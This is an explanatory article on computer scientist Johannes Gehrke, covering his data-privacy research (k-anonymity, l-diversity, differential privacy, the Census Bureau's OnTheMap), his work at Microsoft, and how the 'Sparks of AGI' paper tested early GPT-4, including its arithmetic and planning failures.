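# Johannes Gehrke, the "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" paper and the progress of large AI models

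## From database research and data privacy to Microsoft, 1999 to 2020

Johannes Gehrke is a computer scientist who worked on databases, data mining and data privacy at Cornell University before moving to Microsoft, where he became a Technical Fellow, one of the company's senior technical ranks. With Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and eleven others, he wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which described OpenAI's model GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Gehrke, a database researcher, was probably involved because of his position at Microsoft. By then he had spent years on machine learning in the company's products, and he directed its research laboratory in Redmond, Washington, from 2020 to 2023.

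GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that its makers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Researchers have no agreed definition, so whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition used. Gehrke's earlier research on privacy is relevant to language models because they learn from text that people wrote, some of it personal.

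### Cornell, FAST and Microsoft

Gehrke received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1999 with a thesis on data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data. He taught at Cornell from 1999 to 2015 and supervised 25 doctoral students who completed their degrees, according to Microsoft's profile of him. He co-authored *Database Management Systems*, a standard undergraduate textbook that students call the Cow Book. From 2005 to 2008 he was also chief scientist of the search company FAST.

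He joined Microsoft before he left Cornell. From 2013 to 2020 he held posts in the product groups, where he designed and built the Office Graph (now the Microsoft Graph), which maps the connections between people and their documents, and Delve, an application that uses those connections. He also built the messaging service for Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and meeting software, and Teams features that use deep learning, such as background noise suppression.

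### k-anonymity and l-diversity

The patterns that make a dataset useful to mine can also expose the people in it. "Historically there's little formal foundation of what it means to protect privacy," Gehrke said in the Blavatnik Awards' profile *Johannes Gehrke*. He added that overly strict controls make it hard for researchers to share information, while overly lax ones may let attackers match data to individuals.

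*Privacy in Data Publishing* (Gehrke and Machanavajjhala, 2009), a tutorial for security researchers, included a notorious example of lax privacy protection. In August 2006 the internet company AOL released 21 million web searches with random numbers in place of user names. That month the New York Times traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname.

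Medical records have the same weakness. Sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code together single out an estimated 87% of the US population. Matching those three facts against the voter roll identified the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous insurance data. In response, the computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, which requires every published record to match at least k − 1 others in all the attributes an outsider could look up elsewhere. Publishers usually achieve this by making values less precise, for example by masking the last digits of a ZIP code or replacing an age with a range.

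In this invented example, a clinic wants to publish data on its eight patients without their names. The last two columns show two ways of making ZIP code and age less precise, and both leave each patient's condition readable.

| Patient | ZIP code | Age | Condition | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53103 | 26 | Diabetes | 53xxx, under 40 | 531xx, any age |
| 2 | 53108 | 34 | Diabetes | 53xxx, under 40 | 531xx, any age |
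| 3 | 53204 | 29 | Diabetes | 53xxx, under 40 | 532xx, any age |
| 4 | 53209 | 38 | Diabetes | 53xxx, under 40 | 532xx, any age |
| 5 | 53101 | 45 | Hepatitis | 53xxx, 40 or over | 531xx, any age |
| 6 | 53106 | 52 | Asthma | 53xxx, 40 or over | 531xx, any age |
| 7 | 53202 | 47 | Hepatitis | 53xxx, 40 or over | 532xx, any age |
| 8 | 53207 | 58 | Asthma | 53xxx, 40 or over | 532xx, any age |

Both versions are 4-anonymous, since every record shares its blurred ZIP code and age with three others, but version A is still unsafe. A neighbour who knows that patient 2 is 34 and has been to the clinic can tell that patient 2 has diabetes, because all four of the younger records list it. A colleague of patient 7 can narrow the record down to four, two with hepatitis and two with asthma. If the colleague also knows that patient 7 runs marathons and has never been short of breath, they can infer that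 patient 7 probably has hepatitis.

In 2006 Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues described both weaknesses in *ℓ-Diversity*, naming them the homogeneity attack and the background knowledge attack. They estimated how often the first would succeed by chance. If 60,000 records were split into groups of five and the sensitive attribute had three possible values, all five records would have the same value in about one group in 81, exposing some 740 people. The problem was worse in real data. From 4.6 million sales records from the retailer Lands' End, the team generated all three 3-anonymous versions that blurred the data no more than necessary. Two of them revealed the sensitive value (a cost bracket) for more than 1,000 records. The uniform groups in those versions had more than 100 members on average, so a larger k would not necessarily have helped.

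Their remedy, l-diversity, also requires each group of look-alike records to contain at least *l* "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. An attacker then needs *l* − 1 separate pieces of damaging knowledge to rule out all but one value. Publishers seldom know what an attacker knows, and l-diversity does not require them to guess.

"Well-represented" needs a precise meaning, and one of those that Machanavajjhala and colleagues offered uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of values is spread. If p(s) is the share of a group's records with sensitive value s, every group must satisfy

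−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log *l*

where the sum runs over all the values. In Version A the younger group has a single value with share 1. Its entropy is zero and its *l* is 1, which means no diversity at all. The older group has two values with share ½ each, so its *l* is 2, and a single fact about marathons was enough to break it. In Version B each group has shares of ½, ¼ and ¼. The entropy is 1.5 × log 2, which equals log 2.83, so the table is 2.8-diverse. The neighbour can now be only 50% sure that patient 2 has diabetes. The colleague who rules out asthma for patient 7 is left with two records of diabetes and one of hepatitis.

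The entropy rule can be too strict. Every group can meet it for a given *l* only if the table as a whole does, and the table of a clinic where 90% of patients have heart trouble may not. For such cases the paper has a looser rule, which requires the count of the most common value to be less than a constant c times the combined count of the *l*-th most common value and all rarer ones. Version B, with counts of 2, 1 and 1, passes for *l* = 3 whenever c is above 2. Under both rules, any blurrier version of an l-diverse table is also l-diverse, so the existing search programs for k-anonymity still worked once the team had swapped in the new test.

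A year later, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) raised the main objection in *t-Closeness*, that l-diversity counts values without considering what they mean or how common they are in the whole table. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people test positive for a virus. A group that is half positive and half negative is as diverse as two values allow, but being in it raises a person's apparent chance of being positive from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positives and one negative has the same entropy as a group with one positive and 49 negatives. A group can also leak information when its values are similar. If its diseases are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, the group is 3-diverse, but anyone can tell that all its members have a stomach disease.

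Li and colleagues proposed instead that the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group should lie within a distance *t* of its distribution in the whole table. They measured distance by the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, so a shift from a salary of 3,000 to 4,000 counts for less than a shift from 3,000 to 11,000. If one treats the invented clinic's three conditions as equally far apart, both groups in Version A are at distance 0.5 from the full table, and both groups in Version B are at distance zero. Version B is safe because a researcher can no longer see that all the diabetics were under 40, but people publish medical data to reveal links like this one between age and disease. Li and colleagues accepted this loss, reasoning that seeing such links too clearly is what exposes individuals.

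Another flaw lay in the procedure that produced the tables, so checking only the finished table could not reveal it. In 2007 Wong and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the publisher blurs the data as little as possible can work backwards from the blurring to the records that made it necessary.

### Differential privacy

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the ideal that a database should let nobody learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. Useful data cannot meet that standard. For example, an attacker who knows that a professor earns ten dollars less than the university average can work out the salary from the published average, whether or not the professor's record was in the data. In 2006, Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed a more modest guarantee called differential privacy, under which adding or removing one person's record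 barely changes the probability of any published result. The guarantee applies to the algorithm that produces the result, and it holds whatever the attacker already knows.

In the form that *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives, an algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

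Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The privacy budget is written ε (epsilon). At ε = 0.1, one record can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 2, about 7.4 times. δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare outputs that break this limit. Smaller values of either mean stronger privacy and usually more random noise in the result.

Gehrke and Machanavajjhala's tutorial illustrated the principle with a survey technique from 1965. Each respondent privately flips a coin that lands heads three times in four, then answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully on heads and falsely on tails. People whose true answer is yes say yes with probability ¾, and the rest say yes with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. No single response proves what that person's true answer is, but the total can be used to estimate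 how many people's true answer is yes. If 40% say yes, the true figure is about 30%.

Random noise alone does not protect privacy if the ratio can grow large. In the tutorial's example, a recommendation service keeps each of a customer's ten preferences with 20% probability and otherwise replaces it with a random item from a list of 10,000. If 1% of customers like a particular set of three items, about 98% of the scrambled records containing all three come from customers who really do like them, because those items rarely appear together by chance. The scheme therefore protects people on average but fails badly for a few. The tutorial's solution was to cap the ratio for every possible output, as the formula above does.

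### OnTheMap

The US Census Bureau offered a hard practical test with OnTheMap, its online map of where American workers live and work, which planners use for transport and emergencies. The underlying records are confidential. They are also very sparse, because the country has about 8 million census blocks and the workers at any one workplace live in only a few of them. The Bureau already published synthetic data in place of the real records, using made-up workers whose homes follow the same statistical pattern. But it had no formal guarantee about what the synthetic data might reveal.

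Gehrke, Machanavajjhala and co-authors, including the economist John Abowd, supplied one in *Privacy: Theory Meets Practice on the Map* (2008). They found that some existing definitions of privacy did not apply to the problem and that others, by guarding against very unlikely breaches, made the synthetic data useless. They relaxed the guarantee so that it could fail with a tiny probability.

A November 2008 talk, *Formal Privacy Guarantees and Analytical Validity of OnTheMap Public-Use Data*, gives a small example. Ten people work in one place. An attacker knows that nine of them live in area A and wants to know whether the tenth lives in B or C. Before generating synthetic workers, the agency adds a fictitious 0.1 of a worker to each area. A synthetic worker then lands in B with probability 1.1/10.3, or 0.107, if the tenth person lives in B, and 0.1/10.3, or 0.010, if the tenth person lives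 in C. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is ε, about 2.4. Without the fictitious fraction, the second probability would be zero, so a single synthetic worker in B would prove that a real one lived there, and ε would be infinite.

So every area needs some fictitious weight, and across 8 million blocks those fractions add up to a great many imaginary commuters. Most of the engineering went into limiting the damage:

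- For each workplace the Bureau merged distant home areas into larger units.
- It dropped most far-off areas from which public data showed nobody commuting (98% of those more than 500 miles away).
- It took its starting weights from published commuting statistics.
- It removed some of the remaining low-weight areas at random, which improved accuracy and used up more of the privacy budget.

The Bureau settled on ε = 8.99 and δ = 0.000001. Taken literally, this is a weak bound, since e to the power 8.99 is about 8,000, so one worker's home could in the worst case make an output 8,000 times as likely. To choose the setting, the team compared the real and synthetic distributions of commuting distance and direction at several values of a preliminary ε, before the random removal. Above 4, the two distributions nearly matched for workplaces in general. The match was much worse for groups of fewer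 than ten workers, but it still improved noticeably when the preliminary ε was raised to 4.6, the value the team adopted. Beyond that, the extra accuracy no longer seemed worth the loss of privacy. A Census Bureau working paper on the data behind the map also found that small counts were less reliable. Counts of zero, one or two jobs vary substantially, although users can get better accuracy by adding them up into larger areas.

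In *Protecting The Statistics* (2018), the Census Bureau called itself the first organization to use differential privacy, citing its 2008 OnTheMap, and listed Google, Apple, Microsoft and Uber among later users. The Blavatnik Awards credit Gehrke's research with the first formal privacy guarantee for synthetic data, though the work had several authors and the Bureau's staff had to get it working.

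### The same guarantee in language models

Developers now apply differential privacy when training language models, which can otherwise reproduce passages of their training text word for word. In each training step, they cap the influence of any single example and add random noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the most ambitious public case, a Google model with one billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gehrke was not involved. The Google team looked for memorized training text and detected none. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 11.2, against 39.8 for a comparable Google model without the protection, and the team judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. For anyone who writes rules on training data, the unit of protection matters as much as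 ε. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and repeated sequences count separately, so a person whose details recur across many documents gets much weaker protection than an ε of 2 would provide.

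## Directing the Redmond lab and speaking about large models, 2019 to 2022

By 2019 Gehrke was chief architect and head of machine learning for the Intelligent Communications and Conversations Cloud, the service behind Microsoft Teams, where he built products that ran on other people's data. That July he described the work in a long podcast interview with Microsoft Research (2019), which is probably the most detailed record of his views on machine learning before GPT-4.

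### Software 2.0

Much of the interview was about "Software 2.0", an existing term for replacing hand-written code with trained neural networks. In conventional software, Gehrke explained, a company hires subject experts who turn what they know into code. In Software 2.0, the company collects data instead, and machine learning specialists turn it into a model that does the code's job. Older noise suppression, for example, uses formulas that engineers devise to separate speech from background sound, while a neural network learns the difference from many recordings of both.

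Microsoft Teams had many components that engineers had written at different times, and Gehrke's group was replacing them with deep neural networks. He hoped to ship something before the end of 2019 and more throughout 2020. At least one such network, for noise suppression, reached customers, though Microsoft's profile of him gives no date.

He acknowledged that neural networks had few mature equivalents of the good tools programmers have for testing a program, splitting it into modules, reproducing a result and tracking down errors. "Good luck with debugging the deep net!" he said. He listed some possible tools, including simulated environments and adversarial testing, in which developers feed a network inputs designed to make it fail. On a scale from Software 1.0 to 2.0, he said progress was "maybe at 1.5 or 1.6 or so".

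### Customer data and productivity

Models like these need data about how customers work. Gehrke gave search as an example. A company's employees search far less often than the public searches the web, and their documents rarely link to one another, so a search engine has little data for ranking results. His application Delve made up for this with other signals, such as who had shared a file with whom.

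Gehrke said he had never seen any customer data at Microsoft and could not have logged in to the machines that held it. Delve ranks the colleagues each person works with most, and his engineers could see only how people used the ranking, so they improved their models from that. If someone always clicked on the fifteenth name and never on the first fourteen, the order was probably wrong. His team also used reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts itself in response to feedback, with controls so that it "hopefully doesn't go off the rails".

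These safeguards solve a different problem from differential privacy, which Gehrke did not bring up. They keep engineers away from the raw data but do not limit what a model's output may reveal about one person to another. He had met this problem with Delve, which used only signals already available to the customer, such as a document's version history. Some customers still wanted it turned off because they found it too invasive. He concluded that the information software can "cook" out of data may disturb people more than the separate pieces do, much as with the AOL searches.

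Gehrke contrasted Microsoft's approach to productivity with that of consumer companies that try to hold people's attention. He argued that customers "hire" Microsoft's products to get a job done, so his group did not try to increase the time people spent in the application, "because that's not what you pay us for". He also wanted workplace data to be used to help employees, not to inform a manager that someone had arrived at nine and left at four.

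This assurance is weaker for employees than it sounds, because the customer who pays for Teams at work is usually the employer. Gehrke noted that employers in the United States usually own the data. He answered that both sides benefit when an employee becomes more productive. That is often true, but it offers little protection to someone whose employer wants the data to decide whom to dismiss.

The same year, Gehrke (2019) wrote in the abstract of *Keynote*, a talk for academics, that many of today's activities could be automated, but that there was also "huge potential to dramatically enhance individual productivity".

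### Two jobs at once

In 2020 Gehrke took charge of the Redmond lab while keeping his role on Teams. *Welcome to the Microsoft PhD Summit 2020* (Joshi, Ramos and Gehrke, 2020) lists him as the lab's managing director. He knew the research side well because, while in the product group, he had worked with Microsoft's labs in Redmond, India and Asia and helped supervise research interns.

A biography from 2021 or later lists Gehrke as managing director of the lab and as chief technology officer and head of machine learning for Teams. It accompanies the abstract of another talk on Software 2.0, which he now defined as the "augmentation and replacement" of traditional code with models. The talk focused on how this would affect database systems, his original field.

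The two jobs had different time scales. Teams had to run around the clock, and in 2019 Gehrke was still taking turns as incident manager, getting up at night if the service failed. He said in the podcast that research should begin with many quick experiments and then concentrate on a few bets, but he did not say what his own bets would be.

### The talks of 2022

Gehrke spoke at MIT Technology Review's Future Compute conference for business and technology leaders in May 2022. Microsoft's page for the recording (Strong and Gehrke, 2022) divides an excerpt of his appearance into eight topics with time codes. The longest part, nearly seven minutes, is on human-centred AI and the creative process. Precision medicine takes about five minutes, responsible AI four, sustainable agriculture three, and "Large-scale AI models and the future of software development workflows" two. Climate change and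 exponential trends in machine learning get about a minute each, and the excerpt ends with the use of machine learning to simulate molecules.

The talk covered the lab's projects, as one would expect from its director. Large models were one project among several, although the part on creative work may also have involved them. Two employees of the consulting firm Avanade attended, and their blog post *Looking back on MIT Future Compute* (2022) quotes Gehrke telling the audience to ask "how do we actually take AI and augment and make humans more productive", which was also his theme in 2019.

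Gehrke spoke more directly about large models at the Samsung AI Forum in Seoul on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date comes from the programme, Samsung Research's *Samsung AI Forum 2022* (2022). Samsung's page for the talk misleadingly has 2024 in its web address, but the biography there still lists Gehrke as lab director, a post he left in 2023. According to Samsung's announcement (2022), he was to explain the core technology of "hyperscale AI" and the direction of Microsoft's research. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski spoke earlier that morning on whether large language models are intelligent.

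In the abstract of *Efficient, large scale AI*, Gehrke called AI "a defining technology of our time". He wrote that Microsoft wanted better models for its products and wanted them to be "responsible and fair and mindful of emerging opportunities and risks". He promised to describe what was driving large-scale AI and research that would bring its benefits "to more people more often".

The abstract uses the company's wording about fairness and risk, though the concern may have been sincere. Microsoft Research's *Fireside chat* (2022), the description of a session at Microsoft's Research Summit that year, also calls for AI that is fair, responsible and "mindful of emerging opportunities and risks", and it ends with the same hope about "more people more often". Gehrke did not speak in that session. The abstract is therefore good evidence of Microsoft Research's public position in 2022, but not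 of Gehrke's own concerns.

At the Research Summit he hosted a session on cloud computing. Microsoft Research's *Plenary* (2022) describes presentations on the physical infrastructure, operations and management that future clouds would need. The subject was closer to his own expertise. In the podcast he had complained that people think of the cloud mainly as a way to save money, when its real advantage is that engineers can build on systems others have already made. Large models need computing on this scale, but the description does not mention them.

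### What he foresaw, and what he left out

Gehrke was right in the 2019 interview that neural networks would take over work done by hand-written code, and that the tools for testing and debugging them would lag behind. But he described networks that each did a particular job inside a product, such as one stage in handling a call. He did not foresee a single model that could do many jobs on request, and the transcript never mentions language models. By October 2022, when Microsoft's researchers held a workshop on large models, they could list code generation among the applications.

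AGI does not come up in the podcast either, nor does catastrophic risk. The host asks every guest what could go wrong and whether anything keeps them up at night, and Gehrke cited the need to keep Teams running 24 hours a day. Elsewhere in the conversation he discussed privacy and employee monitoring, but the harms he discussed were ones that an ordinary workplace product could cause.

The evidence for 2022 is thinner, consisting mostly of abstracts and headings. None of them mentions AGI or catastrophic risk, so Gehrke did not advertise either as a topic. He could still have commented on them during the four minutes on responsible AI at Future Compute or in the panel discussion after the Samsung talk.

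Others at Microsoft were closer to the subject. The summary of a Research Summit keynote, Microsoft Research's *Toward AI that empowers more people more of the time* (2022), describes large-scale AI as "increasingly general", meaning it could handle an ever broader range of tasks with little modification. That is a much weaker claim than one of AGI, but it shows that Microsoft Research was already discussing the generality of large models before its researchers published their paper on GPT-4.

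### Did he steer Microsoft Research toward large models?

Redmond researchers certainly worked on large models while Gehrke was in charge. The clearest example is the workshop of 24 October 2022. Microsoft Research's *Efficient Large-Scale AI Workshop* (2022) lists seven organizers, five from Redmond and two from Montréal, and three themes:

- Models should learn new skills quickly, since AI still had only a small number of the skills that people have.
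- They should be cheaper to train and run. One talk, by Mojan Javaheripi of the Redmond lab, presented a way to search for efficient language model designs without training each candidate.
- They should follow human intent, which requires ways for people to intervene and give feedback. Julia Kiseleva, also of Redmond, spoke about systems that learn to understand language by working with people.

Gehrke is not listed as an organizer or a speaker. He is also absent from the Research Summit's session on efficient training, for which Microsoft Research's *Lightning talks* (2022) lists Yuxiong He, Subhabrata Mukherjee and Ahmed Awadallah. His absence means little, since a director need not appear at every event his staff organize, but the documents do connect the technical work to other people.

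The same is true of strategy. Peter Lee became head of Microsoft Research in March 2020, the year Gehrke took over the Redmond lab. At the same time Eric Horvitz, who had run the research labs, became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer. Bekker (2020) reported that Horvitz's new office would cover AI "principles, applications and directions". By 2022 Ashley Llorens was a corporate vice president and managing director of Microsoft Research, and Susan Dumais ran its labs in New England, New York and Montréal. Dumais, Horvitz and Awadallah were the speakers at the Research Summit's fireside chat on which lines of large-scale AI research to pursue next.

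Microsoft also had a large-model team, Microsoft Turing, outside its research division. In *Direct Line with Saurabh Tiwary*, Graham (2022) interviewed the corporate vice president in charge of the team about what it expected from the next language models.

Gehrke probably had some influence, since the director of a lab normally has a say in whom it hires and which projects it supports. His position in Teams also gave him a direct way to bring research into a product with a very large number of users. But the talks, programmes and biographies contain no mention of a large-model project that he started, a researcher he recruited for one or money he moved to one. They support the claim that he directed a lab whose researchers worked on large models and that he presented such work to outside audiences, but not the claim that he turned Microsoft Research toward large models. OpenAI built GPT-4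 outside the lab's own programme, and Microsoft's researchers came to it as testers.

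## What the GPT-4 paper claimed and tested, March 2023

In September 2022, visitors came to Building 99 on Microsoft's Redmond campus to demonstrate GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, attended. He was sceptical and worried about the size of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which by then exceeded a billion dollars. In *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio programme This American Life, Lee recalled that the model answered a school biology question correctly and then gave a sound explanation that used the word "because" repeatedly. He had thought that such systems found correlations but could not follow cause and effect.

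Soon afterwards Microsoft gave access to a limited number of employees, who each had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A small group met every Friday to compare findings. Microsoft's *AI Explainer* describes several months of evaluation by researchers across the company, in partnership with OpenAI. Gehrke's talks from that autumn should be read with this secrecy in mind, because if he already had access when he spoke in Seoul in November 2022, he was not free to mention it.

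"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. That version differed from the GPT-4 that OpenAI released to the public in March 2023, the month the paper appeared.

### The fourteen authors

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (the Sparks paper) lists its fourteen authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Gehrke, Peter Lee and Eric Horvitz were the senior figures. The other eleven were Sébastien Bubeck, Ronen Eldan, Ece Kamar, Varun Chandrasekaran, Yin Tat Lee, Yuanzhi Li, Scott Lundberg, Harsha Nori, Hamid Palangi, Yi Zhang and Marco Tulio Ribeiro. A University of Washington page about a talk by Bubeck, who ran the Machine Learning Foundations group in Redmond, calls him the lead author.

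According to interviews, Bubeck thought of the unicorn test, Eldan spent long sessions discussing advanced mathematics with the model, and Lee gave it a puzzle about what people believe. Neither the radio programme nor Bubeck's long interview in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) connects Gehrke with a particular experiment. As a co-author, he endorsed the paper's conclusions, but his contribution to them is unknown.

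### The claim and the definition behind it

Bubeck and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They said it belonged to a new group of language models, along with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, that showed more general intelligence than earlier AI. They also wrote that the model came "strikingly close to human-level performance" on tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology.

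"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from an editorial that 52 researchers, mostly psychologists, signed in 1994 and that a journal reprinted in 1997. Many other definitions were available, as *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) shows. The editorial describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, quick learning and learning from experience. The paper used "AGI" to mean a system with these abilities at or above human level.

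Gehrke and his co-authors did not think GPT-4 had every ability they counted as part of intelligence. They used coding and mathematics to test reasoning and abstract thought, and games and software tools to test problem-solving. They considered language the model's greatest strength, but were unsure how far it could plan, and gave a whole section to its failures. GPT-4 arguably could not learn from experience at all, because using it did not change the model, although it could pick things up within a single conversation.

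"Incomplete" therefore referred to shortcomings in two or three of the seven abilities in the paper's definition. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that he saw GPT-4 as AGI in lower case. It could discuss and reason about almost any topic, but it would need memory and the ability to learn before he would write the term in capitals. He did not think general intelligence also required a body or the ability to cope with every environment, since people cannot do that either.

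### Why the authors made up their own tests

Machine learning researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck and his coauthors distrusted benchmarks because GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed to them, might contain the test questions or close copies, a problem called contamination. Bubeck cited BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Its makers had put an identifying code in the files so that anyone could check whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

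Later evidence supports the worry. Hou and Ji (2024), in *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, gave the public GPT-4 a set of programming problems. Within five attempts, it solved every problem published before September 2021, when its training data ended. It solved 73% of the later problems, even with the most helpful prompting Hou and Ji tried.

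Bubeck also complained that existing benchmarks had become too easy and that they suited questions with one right answer. If a model writes a film review that is better than the reference review but unlike it, a test that measures similarity will give it a low score. Exams for people have a different flaw, because they don't test abilities that every candidate has. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software jobs, and on Amazon's it outscored every human user of the mock-interview website. But job interviews don't test whether an applicant can remember one day's work the next day, because people can.

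The authors invented tasks that they thought nobody had put online, varied them, and judged the answers themselves. They compared this approach to psychology and acknowledged that it was subjective and informal. For most of the tests, the paper gives only one or a few examples and no success rate, and the judges knew which model had written the answers. Such examples can show that a model can do something at least once, but they are poor evidence of how often it will, which a claim of "human-level performance" would require.

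### The unicorn

Bubeck, whose young daughter loved unicorns, woke one night and asked the model to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in scientific papers by specifying each shape and its coordinates. Early GPT-4 had learned from text and never processed a picture. When Bubeck ran the model's code, it drew a crude but recognizable animal, with an oval body, four rectangles for legs, small squares for hooves, a mane and a yellow triangle for a horn.

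His colleague Kamar suspected that the model had memorized a drawing. To check, the team deleted the horn from the code and turned the animal to face the other way. They gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4, which had no record of the first, and asked it to add the missing horn. GPT-4 put the horn on the head, which meant it had to work out which of the shapes and numbers in the code made up the head.

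The authors also repeated the original request three times over about a month, while OpenAI was refining the model, and the drawings became more detailed each time. In a talk at MIT that spring, Bubeck said the drawings got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety.

Bubeck concluded that the model "really understands what is a unicorn". The horn test makes simple copying unlikely and is better evidence than the drawing. But a model could have learned which parts a unicorn has, and how code for drawing animals usually arranges them, without much understanding beyond that. Bubeck was sure there was no TikZ unicorn online, but could not search the training data to confirm it.

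### Eggs, primes and a missing file

The stacking test, which concerned physical common sense, was to describe a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested using the book as a base and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight. The laptop would go on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap, point up. Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer".

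It is a good answer because the order depends on facts about shape and fragility that the prompt left out. The difference between the two models is clear, but one list of objects isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4 would have done as well with ten others.

In another test, which Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023) picked out along with the unicorn, GPT-4 had to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with a rhyme on every line. The usual proof, Euclid's, starts with a finite list that supposedly contains every prime. Multiplying them all together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so the list is incomplete. GPT-4 put an argument of this kind into verse.

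"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" presented the rhyming proof as a combination of mathematical reasoning and literary skill. The mathematics was the easy part, because Euclid's proof appears in many textbooks and web pages. GPT-4 still had to keep each step of the argument valid while changing the wording to fit the rhymes. This shows flexible use of language but is little evidence that it could find a proof it had never seen.

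The false-belief tests came from child psychology, where researchers use them to check whether a child understands that other people can be wrong about something the child knows. Bubeck and colleagues updated the classic story to make memorization less likely. In their version, Alice saves a photo in one shared online folder, and Bob moves it to another without telling her. GPT-4 answered that Alice would look for the photo in the first folder.

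Lee described a more traditional version to This American Life. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-4 answered that John would expect to find the cat in the basket and Mark would expect it in the box. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing, "since they are not sentient".

Bubeck said he could not distinguish GPT-4's understanding of other minds from an adult's. Lee told the programme that he was still not willing to say the model truly understood. The folder story is a better test than the basket-and-box story, because psychology texts often include stories about someone moving an object between a basket and a box. But the folder story changes only the familiar words and keeps the plot, so even a correct answer could come from a learned pattern.

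### The programming problems

The coding test was closer to an ordinary experiment. It used problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, which automatically runs each solution against a set of test cases. The authors chose problems published after GPT-4's main training ended, so that the model could not have memorized their solutions. They recorded how often it succeeded on the first attempt and within five attempts.

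The table shows the percentage of problems solved in their tests, in OpenAI's own, and in those of Hou and Ji, who used different problems.

| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks paper, one attempt | 68 | 40 | 11 |
| Sparks paper, five attempts | 86 | 60 | 14 |
| OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 | 76 | 26 | 7 |
| Hou and Ji, five attempts | 86 | 58 | 15 |
| Hou and Ji, five attempts with error messages and a tool for running code | 100 | 86 | 33 |

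The second and fourth rows match closely, which is reassuring because Hou and Ji tested a later, public version of the model. As the last row shows, GPT-4 solved more than twice as many hard problems when it could run its code and read the website's error messages.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" compared GPT-4's first-attempt results on LeetCode with the share of users' submissions that the site accepts, and the two were close. The paper warned that this share includes every past submission and that many people paste in published solutions. Hou and Ji avoided the problem by testing GPT-4 on 26 past contests under the contest scoring rules, with error messages and the code tool. It ranked above 85% of the human participants in 21 of them, though seldom among the very best.

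"Strikingly close to human-level" is a fair description of these results. In his interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck made the stronger claim that the model was "absolutely superhuman at coding", which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 11% on hard problems.

### Where early GPT-4 failed

Some failures were on much easier tasks. When asked for the value of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, the model answered 88. It then wrote out the calculation, reached the correct total of 92 and called its first answer a typo.

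Bubeck and colleagues then measured how common such errors were, using random problems of the same form. The model was right 58% of the time with numbers from 0 to 9, 16% with numbers from 10 to 19, 12% with numbers from 20 to 39, and never with numbers between 99 and 199. When they told the model to think step by step and write down every intermediate result before the final answer, accuracy rose to 100% for numbers from 1 to 40 and to 90% for numbers from 1 to 200. The model could do each step but could not do several at once without writing them down.

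Writing out the steps did not help GPT-4 with tasks that required it to know the ending before it began. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes a test in which GPT-4 had to write a short poem whose last sentence used the words of the first in reverse order and still made sense. A person would start by looking for a sentence that works in both directions, such as "dogs chase cats". GPT-4 started with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so its last sentence was "Crowd the across voice his heard I", which makes no sense.

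Bubeck's favourite example was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to reach a new total by changing one number in a sum. To turn 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 into 99, one can work out that the total must rise by 27, or three nines, and change the 4 to a 7. On such puzzles GPT-4 tended to name a number at random and then give a justification for it. After writing a mistake, Bubeck said, the model treated it as true and made further mistakes to justify it.

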